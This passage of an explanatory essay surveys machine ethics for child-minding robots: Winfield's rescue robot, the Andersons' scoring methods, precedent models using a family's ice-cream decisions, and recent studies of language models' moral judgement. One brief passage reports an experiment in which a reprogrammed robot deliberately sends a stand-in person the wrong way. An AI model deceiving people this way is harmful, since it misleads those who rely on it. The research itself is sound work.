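In the experiment, small wheeled robots acted as both the rescuer and the robots in danger. A simulator ran about twice a second and could test about 30 possible moves, projecting each ten seconds ahead. On its own, the rescuer always avoided the hole. When one other robot was in danger, the rescuer always reached it in time, and the other robot's collision avoidance then steered it away from the edge.

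With two robots in danger, the rescuer saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had enough time to save one. But it chose again every half-second, and nothing in its program made it stick to its choice, so it sometimes set off towards one robot and then turned towards the other. A rule to finish one rescue before starting the next would probably have prevented most of these failures. Winfield (2014) says in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the team left out such a rule on purpose, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should make that decision.

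The robot's success depended on information that a child-minder would have to gather. The team gave it the hole's location, a motion-tracking system supplied the other robots' positions, and falling in was scored as bad. If someone had scored the hole as safe, the same program would have let all the robots fall in.

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later showed how easily a programmer can change a robot's aims. Sharkey describes their game, in which one robot stood in for a person choosing between two shells. The first version of a second robot warned the stand-in that it was heading for the wrong shell, another raced it to the prize, and a third deliberately sent it the wrong way.

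### Stepping in between patient and caregiver

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin adapted Arkin's idea of an ethical governor for a home robot meant to mediate between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease weakens control of the facial muscles, so a patient may look bored or unfriendly without feeling that way. A caregiver who misreads the patient's expression may become hurt or impatient. Arkin's military governor blocks a robot's forbidden actions, but the home version was supposed to make the robot intervene when the conversation threatened either person's dignity.

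This task is closer to supervising children than a pill reminder is, because the robot has to notice when a conversation between two people is going wrong. It also shows that reading intentions from faces can fail with adults. The caregiver misreads the patient's face, and a robot that relied on the patient's expression would make the same mistake.

### Whether to stop a child climbing

Suppose a robot uses the Andersons' method to decide whether to stop a child, Ruth, from climbing a tree in the nursery garden or let her carry on. Stopping her scores +1 for safety, −1 for independence and −1 for play. Letting her climb reverses each score.

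The robot still needs a rule for weighing these scores against each other. If it adds them up, stopping her gets −1 and letting her climb gets +1, so it would let her climb any tree, however high. If it always put safety first, it would stop her even on the lowest branch.

GenEth would need some judged cases. A teacher might say to let Ruth climb a low branch over grass but to stop her on a high branch over paving. Both climbs have the same scores, so the program would report a contradiction. The teacher would reply that the high branch is more dangerous and change its safety scores to +2 for stopping and −2 for letting her climb. The differences, stopping minus letting her climb, would then be:

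| Climb | Teacher's decision | Safety | Independence | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low branch over grass | Let her climb | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| High branch over paving | Stop her | +4 | −2 | −2 |

The program would learn to stop her if the difference in safety is at least 3, and otherwise to let her climb. This principle is sensible, and the program would apply the teacher's judgement the same way every day.

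Suppose that Ruth is on a middle branch, over wood chips, and the bark is damp. The decision depends on whether this climb scores 1 or 2 for danger, which the principle cannot determine. If Ruth climbs every weekend with her mother, a 1 may be right for her. Oscar, who often trips, might deserve a 2 on the same branch. Choosing the score therefore takes most of the judgment needed to make the decision.

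In the medicine case, a doctor had already recorded what would happen if the patient missed a dose. No one provides such a record for a child climbing a tree. A machine could probably measure the height of the branch and recognise paving, and Winfield's robot shows that predicting a simple movement is feasible. But the machine would need to know this child longer or observe her better to tell how well she climbs or whether she has just become frightened.

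The other scores can change too. If Ruth has been timid all year and this is her first climb, independence may matter more than usual. A machine using the learned principle would still stop her on the high branch, because the teacher's two cases don't justify an exception.

Most teachers would also think of other options, such as standing under the branch with their arms out. That keeps Ruth fairly safe without spoiling the climb, but it leaves the other children unsupervised, which adds another duty to weigh. The Andersons' imagined EthEl ranks several actions at once, so the method can include this option if somebody thinks to add it.

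A language model could now read a description of the climb and suggest a score for danger, which none of these older systems could do. The hard part of the decision would then depend on the language model. The learned principle might still help keep similar decisions consistent and show a parent why the robot stopped one child and not another.

### Narrow systems and their successors

Sharkey credits the Andersons and Winfield with making their methods work on real robots, but she finds the results "disappointingly limited in their scope". She would call Winfield's robot a safety system and the Andersons' a reminder system for patients. Arkin's governor for military robots covers more situations, but he had tested it only in constrained simulations.

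The builders accept much of this. Winfield and colleagues presented their robot as a proof of principle, and Winfield argued that even minimally ethical robots could be useful. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes a defender of his robot, who says it can attend to consequences, one kind of moral consideration, but does not claim it can choose the right action overall. In Elektor, the builders' side expects further progress to require better sensing and a more elaborate design. There is a separate dispute about whether such a robot should be called "ethical".

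The Andersons admitted that their system was limited but thought it could scale up to a wider range of decisions. GenEth partly supports this view, since the same program learned principles for four quite different subjects. But each subject needed its own cases, and people had to supply the scores.

The Andersons also keep their scope narrow on principle. They say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists lack a consensus, and they expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. That seems plausible for medicine reminders but less so for discipline, given how differently American parents said they would respond to the same outburst in the guessing-game experiment. Parents aren't ethicists, but ethicists probably don't agree closely about when to tell off a four-year-old either. If they don't, the Andersons'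 condition would keep machines out of many of the decisions that Sharkey worries about.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the use of the Andersons' method in both a simulated and a physical robot. Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed *METHAD*, an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in medical institutions. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) treats avoiding harm as a basic principle for healthcare robots and sets out the difficulties of designing robots to follow it.

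A more recent proposal would have a care robot weigh a person's character and the quality of the act as well as its consequences. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, people would still need to evaluate this approach constantly. An advantage for judging children is that the robot would consider more than results, but it would need a way to learn about the child's character.

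Companion robots now do parts of EthEl's job. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp and sits beside a touch screen in the user's home. It can track the user's medicines by itself and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. It also has a fixed limit of the older kind, since it can't access the user's financial data even if the user asks.

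## Deciding from past cases: when a child should get a treat

Parents usually decide on treats one request at a time and rarely write down a policy in advance. A child who says "but you let Emma have one" is citing a precedent, an earlier decision that limits what a parent can fairly do now. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked out how a collection of such decisions could guide later ones without a complete set of written rules. One of the main accounts comes from John Horty, whose logic of default rules can handle exceptions to a ban on hitting.

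*The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) uses the standard example of two parents, Jack and Jo, whose children, Emma and Max, sometimes ask for ice cream. The answer depends on how the child has behaved, and the parents want their decisions to be consistent with each other's.

### The reason model

A factor is a feature of a case that counts for or against a decision. Folding clothes and making the bed count in favour of ice cream. Throwing toys on the floor, being inattentive in class and interrupting the teacher count against it. Jack and Jo start without any figures for how much each factor matters and settle that gradually by deciding cases.

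Suppose that on Monday Emma folded her clothes, but also threw her toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo lets her have ice cream because she folded her clothes. In Horty's reason model, Jo's decision establishes that folding clothes outweighs thrown toys and inattention together, and therefore outweighs either alone. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) sets out the general idea that later decisions must be consistent with how earlier ones balanced the reasons.

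More exactly, suppose a parent grants a treat for reason R although a set of opposing factors O is present. A later child must also get the treat if:

- the new case includes everything in R, and
- every opposing factor in the new case belongs to O.

If the new case has an opposing factor outside O, this precedent leaves the parent free to refuse, which lawyers call distinguishing the earlier case. Refusals constrain later decisions in the same way, with the two sides reversed. The family's week might go like this:

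| Case | For a treat | Against | Do earlier cases settle it? | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Emma | Folded clothes | Threw toys, inattentive | No, it is the first | Yes, because she folded her clothes |
| Tuesday, Max | Folded clothes | Inattentive | Yes, he must get one | Yes, for the same reason |
| Wednesday, Emma | Folded clothes | Interrupted teacher | No | No, because she interrupted |
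| Thursday, Max | Folded clothes, made bed | Interrupted teacher | No | Yes, because he did both chores |

On Tuesday Jack would rather refuse Max a treat. But Max folded clothes, which Jo rewarded Emma for on Monday, and his only fault is inattention, which Emma showed too. Refusing him would mean that inattention outweighs folding clothes, and Jo has already decided the opposite.

Nobody has made a decision about interrupting a teacher before, so on Wednesday Jack can give the treat or refuse it. He refuses, and from then on interrupting a teacher outweighs folding clothes. On Thursday Max has also interrupted his teacher, but he has both folded his clothes and made his bed. Jack ranked the interruption above folding clothes alone, so Jo is free to decide that the two chores together outweigh it.

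Jack and Jo could also write this history as a rule that gains exceptions. After Monday, any child who folds their clothes gets ice cream. On Wednesday Jack adds "unless the child interrupted the teacher", and on Thursday Jo limits his exception to children who haven't made their beds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, courts that narrow an earlier ruling in this way must keep the factors in the original ruling, and the narrower version must still support the original result. Jack could not have added "unless the child was inattentive", because Emma was inattentive on Monday and the rule must still give her ice cream.

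The reason a parent gives affects which later cases the decision settles. If Jo had said on Thursday that Max could have ice cream because he made his bed, a later child who made the bed and interrupted the teacher would have to get ice cream too, even if there were clothes all over the floor. The result model is more cautious and ignores the stated reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that this amounts to treating every favourable factor in the case as part of the reason. A precedent then settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong in every listed respect.

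### From folded clothes to good behaviour

So far the factors lead straight to the decision, but parents often make a more general judgement first, such as whether the child behaved well at home. Canavotto and Horty therefore arrange the factors in a hierarchy, with basic facts at the bottom. Folding clothes, for example, supports the intermediate judgement "tidied the room", which in turn supports "behaved at home". Inattention and interrupting support "misbehaved at school". Whether the child gets ice cream depends on the judgements about home and school.

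Suppose that Monday's decision is the only one so far, and that Jo explained it more fully. Jo reasoned that Emma had tidied her room, because she folded her clothes, and had therefore behaved at home. Emma had also been inattentive, and so had misbehaved at school. Jo allowed the ice cream because good behaviour at home mattered more. Now Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

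Max's case has no basic fact in common with Emma's, so if the parents record only the basic facts, Jack is free to refuse the treat. But Canavotto and Horty point out that the cases are the same at the level of Jo's reasoning, because each child behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Jo has already decided that the good behaviour at home outweighs the bad behaviour at school, so Jack has to allow the treat. They argue that a record saying only that folded clothes outweighed thrown toys and inattention would leave out Jo's real reason.

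Deciding at the higher level would be very useful to a machine. The example has six basic facts (the sixth is handing in homework), which can combine in 64 ways, but there are only four combinations of whether the child behaved at home and whether they misbehaved at school. A few decisions about these combinations could settle many situations that no parent had yet faced.

### Bench-Capon's objection

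Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who had worked with Horty on the reason model, thinks this goes too far. He first argued that intermediate judgements have no standing in the law, because the researchers who build the models invent them to describe what judges do. Canavotto and Horty were willing to accept that for the areas of law he had in mind, but replied that they were interested in more than law, and that families broadly agree that making a bed is part of tidying a room.

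His other objection applies to families too. Bench-Capon (2024), in *Intermediate factors and precedential constraint*, argues that different facts can support the same judgement with different strength. Interrupting a teacher and not listening both count as misbehaving at school, but Jack may think interrupting is worse because it disrupts the whole class, while inattention affects only the child. He can then decide that Max's interrupting outweighs making his bed, and refuse him a treat, without contradicting Jo, who decided only that folding clothes outweighs inattention. (Bench-Capon swaps the children's roles, but the argument is the same.)

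Bench-Capon goes on to argue that the higher-level ranking is either unsafe or unnecessary:

1. "Home matters more than school" is reliable only if it holds for every way of behaving well at home and every way of misbehaving at school.
2. The parents can find that out only by deciding the various combinations, such as folded clothes against interrupting and a made bed against inattention.
3. Once they have decided them all, the rankings of basic facts already settle every case that the general ranking would settle.

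Bench-Capon would still use intermediate judgements to explain decisions. A child who hears only that interrupting outweighs making a bed may not see how the two are related. His paper includes a program for the ice cream cases that makes decisions from the basic facts but explains them in more general terms, citing the earlier case for each step. It might explain, for example, that the room was tidy because the child folded their clothes, and that behaviour at home was therefore good. But it gives only the winning side's reasons, so a child who was refused ice cream would not hear that making the bed had counted in their favour. Bench-Capon acknowledges that the loser may find this unsatisfying and suggests how to produce a fuller explanation.

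The argument seems right about what Jack is entitled to do if Jo was thinking only of folded clothes and inattention, but she may have meant something broader. Bench-Capon points out that "you folded your clothes" and "you behaved at home" suggest different precedents, and that a parent might say both in one sentence. A machine working from what Jo said would have to guess how broadly she meant her decision to apply.

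### Why homework earns nothing

A related dispute concerns facts that affect a decision without being reasons for it. Suppose Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but was inattentive in class. Jo judges that the homework makes up for the inattention, and allows ice cream because Emma behaved at home. Canavotto and Horty deny that the homework is part of the reason for the treat, because parents expect homework and wouldn't give ice cream for it alone. They call the homework an enabler, a term from Dancy, because it stops Emma's behaviour at school from counting against her and so lets the folded clothes justify a treat.

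This causes trouble when Max asks for ice cream after he has folded his clothes but been inattentive and handed in no homework. If the record gives folded clothes as Jo's only reason, Jack has to say yes, even though Emma was excused because of her homework. Canavotto and Horty accept that the standard reason model can't represent this difference, and suggest refining it.

Bench-Capon solves this by putting both facts into the recorded reason. "If she did her homework, then folding her clothes earns a treat" is logically equivalent to "doing her homework and folding her clothes together earn a treat". Jack is then free to refuse Max. Bench-Capon grants that the distinction still helps to explain the decision, and his program tells a child who has only handed in homework that they have done nothing to earn ice cream.

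### Grading behaviour instead of ticking a box

Prakken and van Woerkom (December 2025) reply formally to Bench-Capon in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*. They say that his examples treat intermediate judgements as matters of degree. For example, behaviour at school can be better or worse, which a yes-or-no judgement such as "misbehaved at school" does not capture. They therefore replace these judgements with graded ones, which they call dimensions, and show that Jack can then refuse Max without giving up the hierarchy.

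The figures are invented, and only their order matters. Higher numbers are better for the child. The children again have the roles that Canavotto and Horty gave them.

| | Emma (got ice cream) | Max (asking now) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Folded clothes, inattentive | Made bed, interrupted teacher |
| Tidiness of room | 2 | 3 |
| Behaviour at home | 2 | 3 |
| Behaviour at school | 3 | Not yet decided |

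Under the precedent of Emma's case, Jack must give Max a treat only if Max did at least as well as she did both at home and at school. At home he did better. Nobody has graded his behaviour at school, so the only way to show that it deserves at least a 3 is to compare the basic facts with Emma's. Max interrupted his teacher and Emma did not, so the precedent doesn't settle his case and Jack can refuse. If Max had only been inattentive, his behaviour at school would have been no worse than Emma's, and Jack would have had to say yes, even though one child folded clothes and the other made a bed.

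This answers the objection that a hierarchy must treat all misbehaviour at school as equally bad. It also keeps some of the hierarchy's usefulness, because a made bed can stand in for folded clothes. But that substitution works only because someone has graded Max's room at 3. The Andersons' program GenEth had the same weakness, since people had to supply its scores.

Prakken and van Woerkom defend the hierarchical version of the result model that van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*. Canavotto and Horty's hierarchy belongs to the reason model, and according to Prakken and van Woerkom nobody has yet produced a graded version of that. They also argue that Bench-Capon's objection applies to the model Bench-Capon prefers, which relies on basic facts such as "threw toys". Basic facts come in degrees too, since a child may throw two toys or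 twenty, gently or violently. If varying strength is a reason to distrust "misbehaved at school", it is also a reason to distrust "threw toys".

### A robot childminder

Canavotto and Horty say they study legal reasoning to understand how people reason about what they ought to do, and they expect the results to be useful in the ethics of AI. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Canavotto presented work with Horty and Eric Pacuit on applying the reason model to machine ethics. The work included a possible application to the design of a robot childminder, a machine very close to the one that worries Sharkey. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (University of Maryland, 2023), which announces a later talk by Canavotto, describes the approach as a hybrid in which people build up a body of norms piece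 by piece, in response to particular circumstances.

When a child asks for ice cream, a robot childminder of this kind could list the factors and check them against the parents' past decisions. If those decisions settle the case, the robot would follow them and be able to say which one it relied on. If they don't, it would ask Jack or Jo and store the answer with the reason for it.

This partly answers Sharkey's objection to preset rules. The parents don't have to imagine every combination of chores and misdeeds in advance, because they decide about interrupting a teacher on the day a child does it. The robot can also detect when nobody has decided on a combination of known factors, which a fixed list of rules doesn't provide for. At first it would have to ask the parents about nearly everything. The delay hardly matters for ice cream, which can wait until a parent answers the phone, but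 it would matter if the robot had to decide whether to break up a fight.

Precedents could also help people check machines that learn by other means. Van Woerkom and colleagues describe work that treats a system's training examples as past cases and uses them to explain its output. If such a system refused Max a treat, his parents could look for an earlier case that supports the refusal, or find that none does.

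### Who decides which factors are present

The robot can compare cases only after someone has described them. Canavotto and Horty define basic facts as those whose application nobody disputes. "Made the bed" may come close, but "inattentive in class" is open to dispute because a child staring out of the window may be thinking about the lesson, the difficulty Sharkey raised about quiet pupils. Similarly, when Amina shouted "Seven!" in the maths lesson, she either interrupted the teacher or answered, depending on whether the teacher had just asked a question. The model takes these interpretations as given.

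Someone also has to decide at what point a factor starts to apply. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) calls this the "switching point". In a trade secrets dispute, telling a few outsiders may not affect a company's claim, but telling enough of them weakens it. Jack and Jo would need a similar point for toys on the floor. If Jack applies the factor at one toy and Jo at ten, they could follow the same precedents faithfully and still treat the children differently. The phrase "toys on the floor" is open-textured, like "vehicle" in the rule about the park, and a record of past decisions reduces the doubt only where the parents have already dealt with something similar.

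Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that cases are difficult to break down into factors and that judges rarely mention factors explicitly. They also note that whether the facts count as one factor or several depends partly on how the analyst describes them, so the number of factors on each side shouldn't decide a case.

Even a simple case is easy to enter wrongly. The program printed in Bench-Capon's paper lists the child who was inattentive on Monday as having interrupted the teacher. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper's text describes the child correctly. With that entry, the child would not get the ice cream under the program's rules, although the parent had allowed it.

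A factor missing from the list does more damage. If a teacher had once told off another child for hitting in similar circumstances, the robot would treat the case of the boy with the tic as already settled. The model lets people distinguish a case once they notice what is different about it, but the robot would have no reason to ask anyone about the boy.

### Consistent parents can be unfair

Parents will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose Jo allows ice cream for a child who folded their clothes but was inattentive. Jack, who doesn't know this, refuses it to a child who was inattentive but folded their clothes and made the bed. If the next child is just like the one Jack refused, Jo's decision requires allowing the ice cream, while Jack's requires refusing it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with the same structure from trade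 secrets law. Such conflicts are probably common. Horty and Bench-Capon cite research showing that one can rarely find a theory that explains every decision in a large collection of legal cases. A robot could at least point out the conflict and ask the parents to settle it.

Even if Jack and Jo never contradicted each other, it isn't obvious that they should be bound by what they did last week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that individuals, unlike courts, usually feel free to change their minds. They have more reason to stick to an earlier decision if someone has come to rely on it, as children often do. Parents can prevent this reliance by saying in advance that a birthday treat sets no precedent.

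Consistency matters most when there is no single right answer. Nobody can prove that making a bed deserves ice cream, but if Emma got ice cream for making hers, Max can fairly complain when he makes his and gets none. Many decisions about treats are like this, so they are a good subject for the model.

The argument is much weaker when the first decision was wrong. In the encyclopedia's words, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." Suppose Max has a condition that makes it hard to sit still in class, and Jo refuses him ice cream for being inattentive. Refusing Emma for the same reason the next day would be consistent, but it would not make the decision about Max any fairer. If inattention always counts equally against both children, Max will keep losing treats for something he can't easily control.

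Higher courts can overrule bad precedents, and Jack and Jo could do the same. But they would first have to notice the mistake, and a robot that only checked new decisions against old ones would not find it.

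## Moral judgement in language models

A robot childminder that follows the parents' precedents will miss a fact, such as a boy's tic, that nobody has put on its list of factors. A language model has no such list, but it has learned from text in which people describe, excuse and condemn one another's behaviour, and some of that text is about tics. Sharkey's fourth premise is that programmers can't foresee every situation, but they may not need to if the model has learned enough from this text.

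### Learning norms instead of programming them

The psychologist Bertram Malle agrees with Sharkey about preset rules. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (2015), he says he thinks it would be "pointless" to program a robot with the whole network of human norms, because there are too many and they depend heavily on context. People also have to adjust norms when two conflict, and new situations call for new ones. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculates that people know more norms than words. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz call it impossible to program every norm in advance.

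Malle's alternative is based on how children learn. They seldom hear abstract rules, but are told "that was naughty" about something that has just happened, and a strong reaction from an adult marks it as important. They learn the general principles later. Malle suggests that a robot could practise on novels, conversations and films, check its conclusions with people, and learn from direct teaching. Such robots would be "raised, not programmed". Robohub adds that text alone may not be enough, because the robot would need video showing how people respond when someone breaks a norm.

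Riedl and Harrison's agent, which learned from stories to get a medicine without stealing it, was a small version of the same idea. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) calls the system Quixote. According to Sharkey, Riedl and Harrison hoped eventually to use all the stories of a culture, assuming that conventional stories would outweigh the subversive ones. But conventional stories aren't always a good guide to treating children, since many older school stories take caning for granted.

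Delphi, an early language model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), gave short moral verdicts on everyday situations. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues accept that it modelled common intuitions well, but they don't think this amounts to moral reasoning. They compare it to a system that predicts how people answer maths questions, which would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, without understanding any maths. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who found that language models could outscore people on sets of ethical questions while making basic errors that people rarely make, and who could reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

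### Which changes should matter

Suppose a teacher types "Oscar pushed Ruth" and asks a language model whether to tell him off. If the model's answer changes when the circumstances change, it isn't necessarily unreliable, because a good judge of children would change their mind too. Whether it is unreliable depends on what changed its answer.

| Change to the teacher's message | Should the answer change? |
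|---|---|
| A swing was about to hit Ruth | Yes, he may have been protecting her |
| They were playing a pushing game | Yes, probably |
| It was a Tuesday | No |
| "Shoved" replaces "pushed" | Only if he pushed her harder |
| "Let it pass" comes before "tell him off" in the list of options | No |

A model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable but would miss facts that should change its judgement. Researchers therefore need to test both whether a model responds to facts that matter and whether it ignores those that don't. A child's name, for example, should make no difference, as a matter of fairness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent road map for evaluating moral competence, in which Haas and colleagues treat this mixture of relevant and irrelevant considerations as one of three main difficulties.

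### Twenty-two models and three kinds of context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how much added context changes a model's choices. They started with dilemmas in which someone must either keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then used GPT-4o to write versions that each added one piece of context, and checked these by hand. This gave them 302 dilemmas, though not every one suited all three kinds of added context.

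- **Consequences:** the text spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, for example "to prevent greater loss of life".
- **Emotion:** it describes the suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams".
- **Relationship:** it replaces strangers with people close to the one deciding, so that "hostages" becomes "your family".

The description of Amina's choice, when a bigger boy had her little brother by the throat, could vary in the same ways. It could stress that her brother couldn't breathe, focus on his terrified face, or replace him with a boy she had never met.

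The 22 models came from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each answered every version 60 times, with three ways of asking the question, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions. Averaging over these removes much of the effect of irrelevant wording. The main measure is a subtraction:

shift = P(break the rule, with the addition) − P(break the rule, without it)

If a model broke the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original (20%) and 18 of 60 with the addition (30%), the shift would be 10 percentage points.

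With nothing added, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it when the context changed, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that started out strict changed about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed less than their predecessors, while newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, changed more.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models', but relationship had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3). The average order for the models was the reverse, though some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded most to emotion and relationship.

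Models that agreed with people more often on the plain dilemmas did not always respond to context more as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the plain dilemmas, but its shifts for consequences and emotion followed theirs fairly well (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61). GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65%, but its correlations were lower (0.40 and 0.50). Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank models reliably, but a school that has checked a model against its teachers' views on simple cases can't assume that the model and the teachers will still agree once the circumstances are added.

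It is also unclear how much of this sensitivity is desirable. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to change the emphasis while keeping the main outcomes fixed. In the hostage case, "to prevent greater loss of life" adds little that the reader didn't know. Some of the shift may therefore be a response to how strongly the text makes a point, which is closer to the "shoved" row of the table than to the swing. If so, a parent who described a playground fight dramatically could get a different verdict from one who described it dully. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no comparison with morally irrelevant additions, which would help to separate the effect of moral content from that of emphasis. They also had the models choose an action, which is a different task from judging what somebody else did.

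### Turning sensitivity up or down

Sauter and Schirmer found a way to adjust these reactions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. They recorded these for each dilemma with and without an addition and subtracted one from the other. Averaging the differences, with more weight on cases where the addition had changed the model's choice, gave a direction *s* for each kind of context. They then altered the activations as the model answered:

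new activations = old activations + α × *s*

A positive α made the model more sensitive to that kind of context, and a negative one made it less sensitive. They also rescaled the result to its original size. At α = −5, the added context no longer made the model more likely to break the rule, but the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

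Instructing the model to ignore the context worked better than this method for consequences, but not for emotion or relationship. Neither method determines how much weight the context should get. A head teacher might want a model that isn't more lenient with the children of people it "knows", but wouldn't want one that ignores what would have happened to Amina's brother. The method reduces the weight of a whole category at once, including in cases where it should count.

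### Noticing what matters

The people who write these dilemmas have already picked out many of the morally relevant details. Kilov and colleagues point out that a typical vignette leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded verbs such as "steal", and ends with a question that points to the moral problem. "Oscar hit Ruth because she took his truck" is a vignette of this kind. Someone watching the children would also have seen a spilled drink, a game of tag and two other arguments, and would have had to work out that the truck was what mattered.

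Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this matters. They gave each case to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The models had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers, without having to decide what the correct answer was.

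The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new cases with loaded language removed and irrelevant details mixed in. On these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

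The differences are modest, though Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. Their estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features would beat the public's about 53% of the time on the published vignettes and 41% on the new ones. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, but used each model's first attempt. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data, so some of the fall could come from losing that advantage rather than from the clutter.

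### A newer and more hopeful test

In July 2026, some of the same researchers reported better results with newer models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. To avoid the expense of human comparisons and the circularity of asking one model to mark another's moral sensitivity, the researchers measured whether each model listed the same morally relevant features before and after changes that shouldn't matter.

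1. GPT-5.4 wrote a large set of cases, from which they selected 1,000 on subjects ranging from family life to institutions.
2. They added clutter to each: a short unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else.
3. Each model listed the morally relevant features in the clean and cluttered versions.
4. Another program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning. They matched it with the closest feature on the other list and averaged the similarities, where 1 is the highest possible score.

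Pairs of lists from unrelated cases provided a baseline for a bad score, averaging between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. Lists from the clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about as low as the unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

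This is good evidence that current models can keep track of the subject of a moral case when the surrounding text is distracting. It is weaker evidence that they identify every feature that matters, because the score is an average. Suppose a model lists ten features of a playground incident. After someone adds distracting text, nine still match at 0.9, but "he has a tic" is missing from the new list and its closest match scores only 0.6. The average is 0.87, which would count as a success, although the model has omitted the one fact that should decide the case.

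Kilov and colleagues also caution that a model that produced the same vague list for every version would look perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases, and they recommend occasional quality checks. The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because one measured how good the lists were and the other measured how much they changed, and the models were about a year apart.

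### The quality of the reasoning

A model can give an acceptable answer for bad reasons, or for none. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. This matters for children because a machine that judges Oscar's behaviour correctly by luck may misjudge it the next time.

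*MoReBench* (2025) scores how models reason. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 scenarios, at least 20 for each. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a person the decision affects, or to avoid recommending something harmful. Another model checked which criteria the reasoning met. This approach suits questions of discipline, where two sensible teachers may disagree. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets of arguments scored about equally.

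The 14 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. On average, their reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but its scores for individual models average 47.9%.) Qwen3-235B scored highest on weighing, at 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, at 27%. In one case, GPT-5-mini connected children's reliance on AI chess tutors with weaker play in an upcoming tournament, but Gemini did not.

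Scores on maths and programming tests didn't predict scores on *MoReBench*, and the largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one. *MoReBench* scored the intermediate reasoning that models wrote down, so larger models may have scored lower because they work out more without writing it down, rather than because they reason less well. For the closed models, it could use only summaries of that reasoning. When it corrected for length, the largest models came top in four of the five families where this comparison was possible.

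### Answering children's moral questions

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. The ten subjects in its benchmark, KIDBench, include moral reasoning, bullying and school conduct. One question is "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" In another version, the child explains that a friend's drawing looked funny but they called it the best ever. The models' task is to answer the child well, rather than to decide whether the child did wrong.

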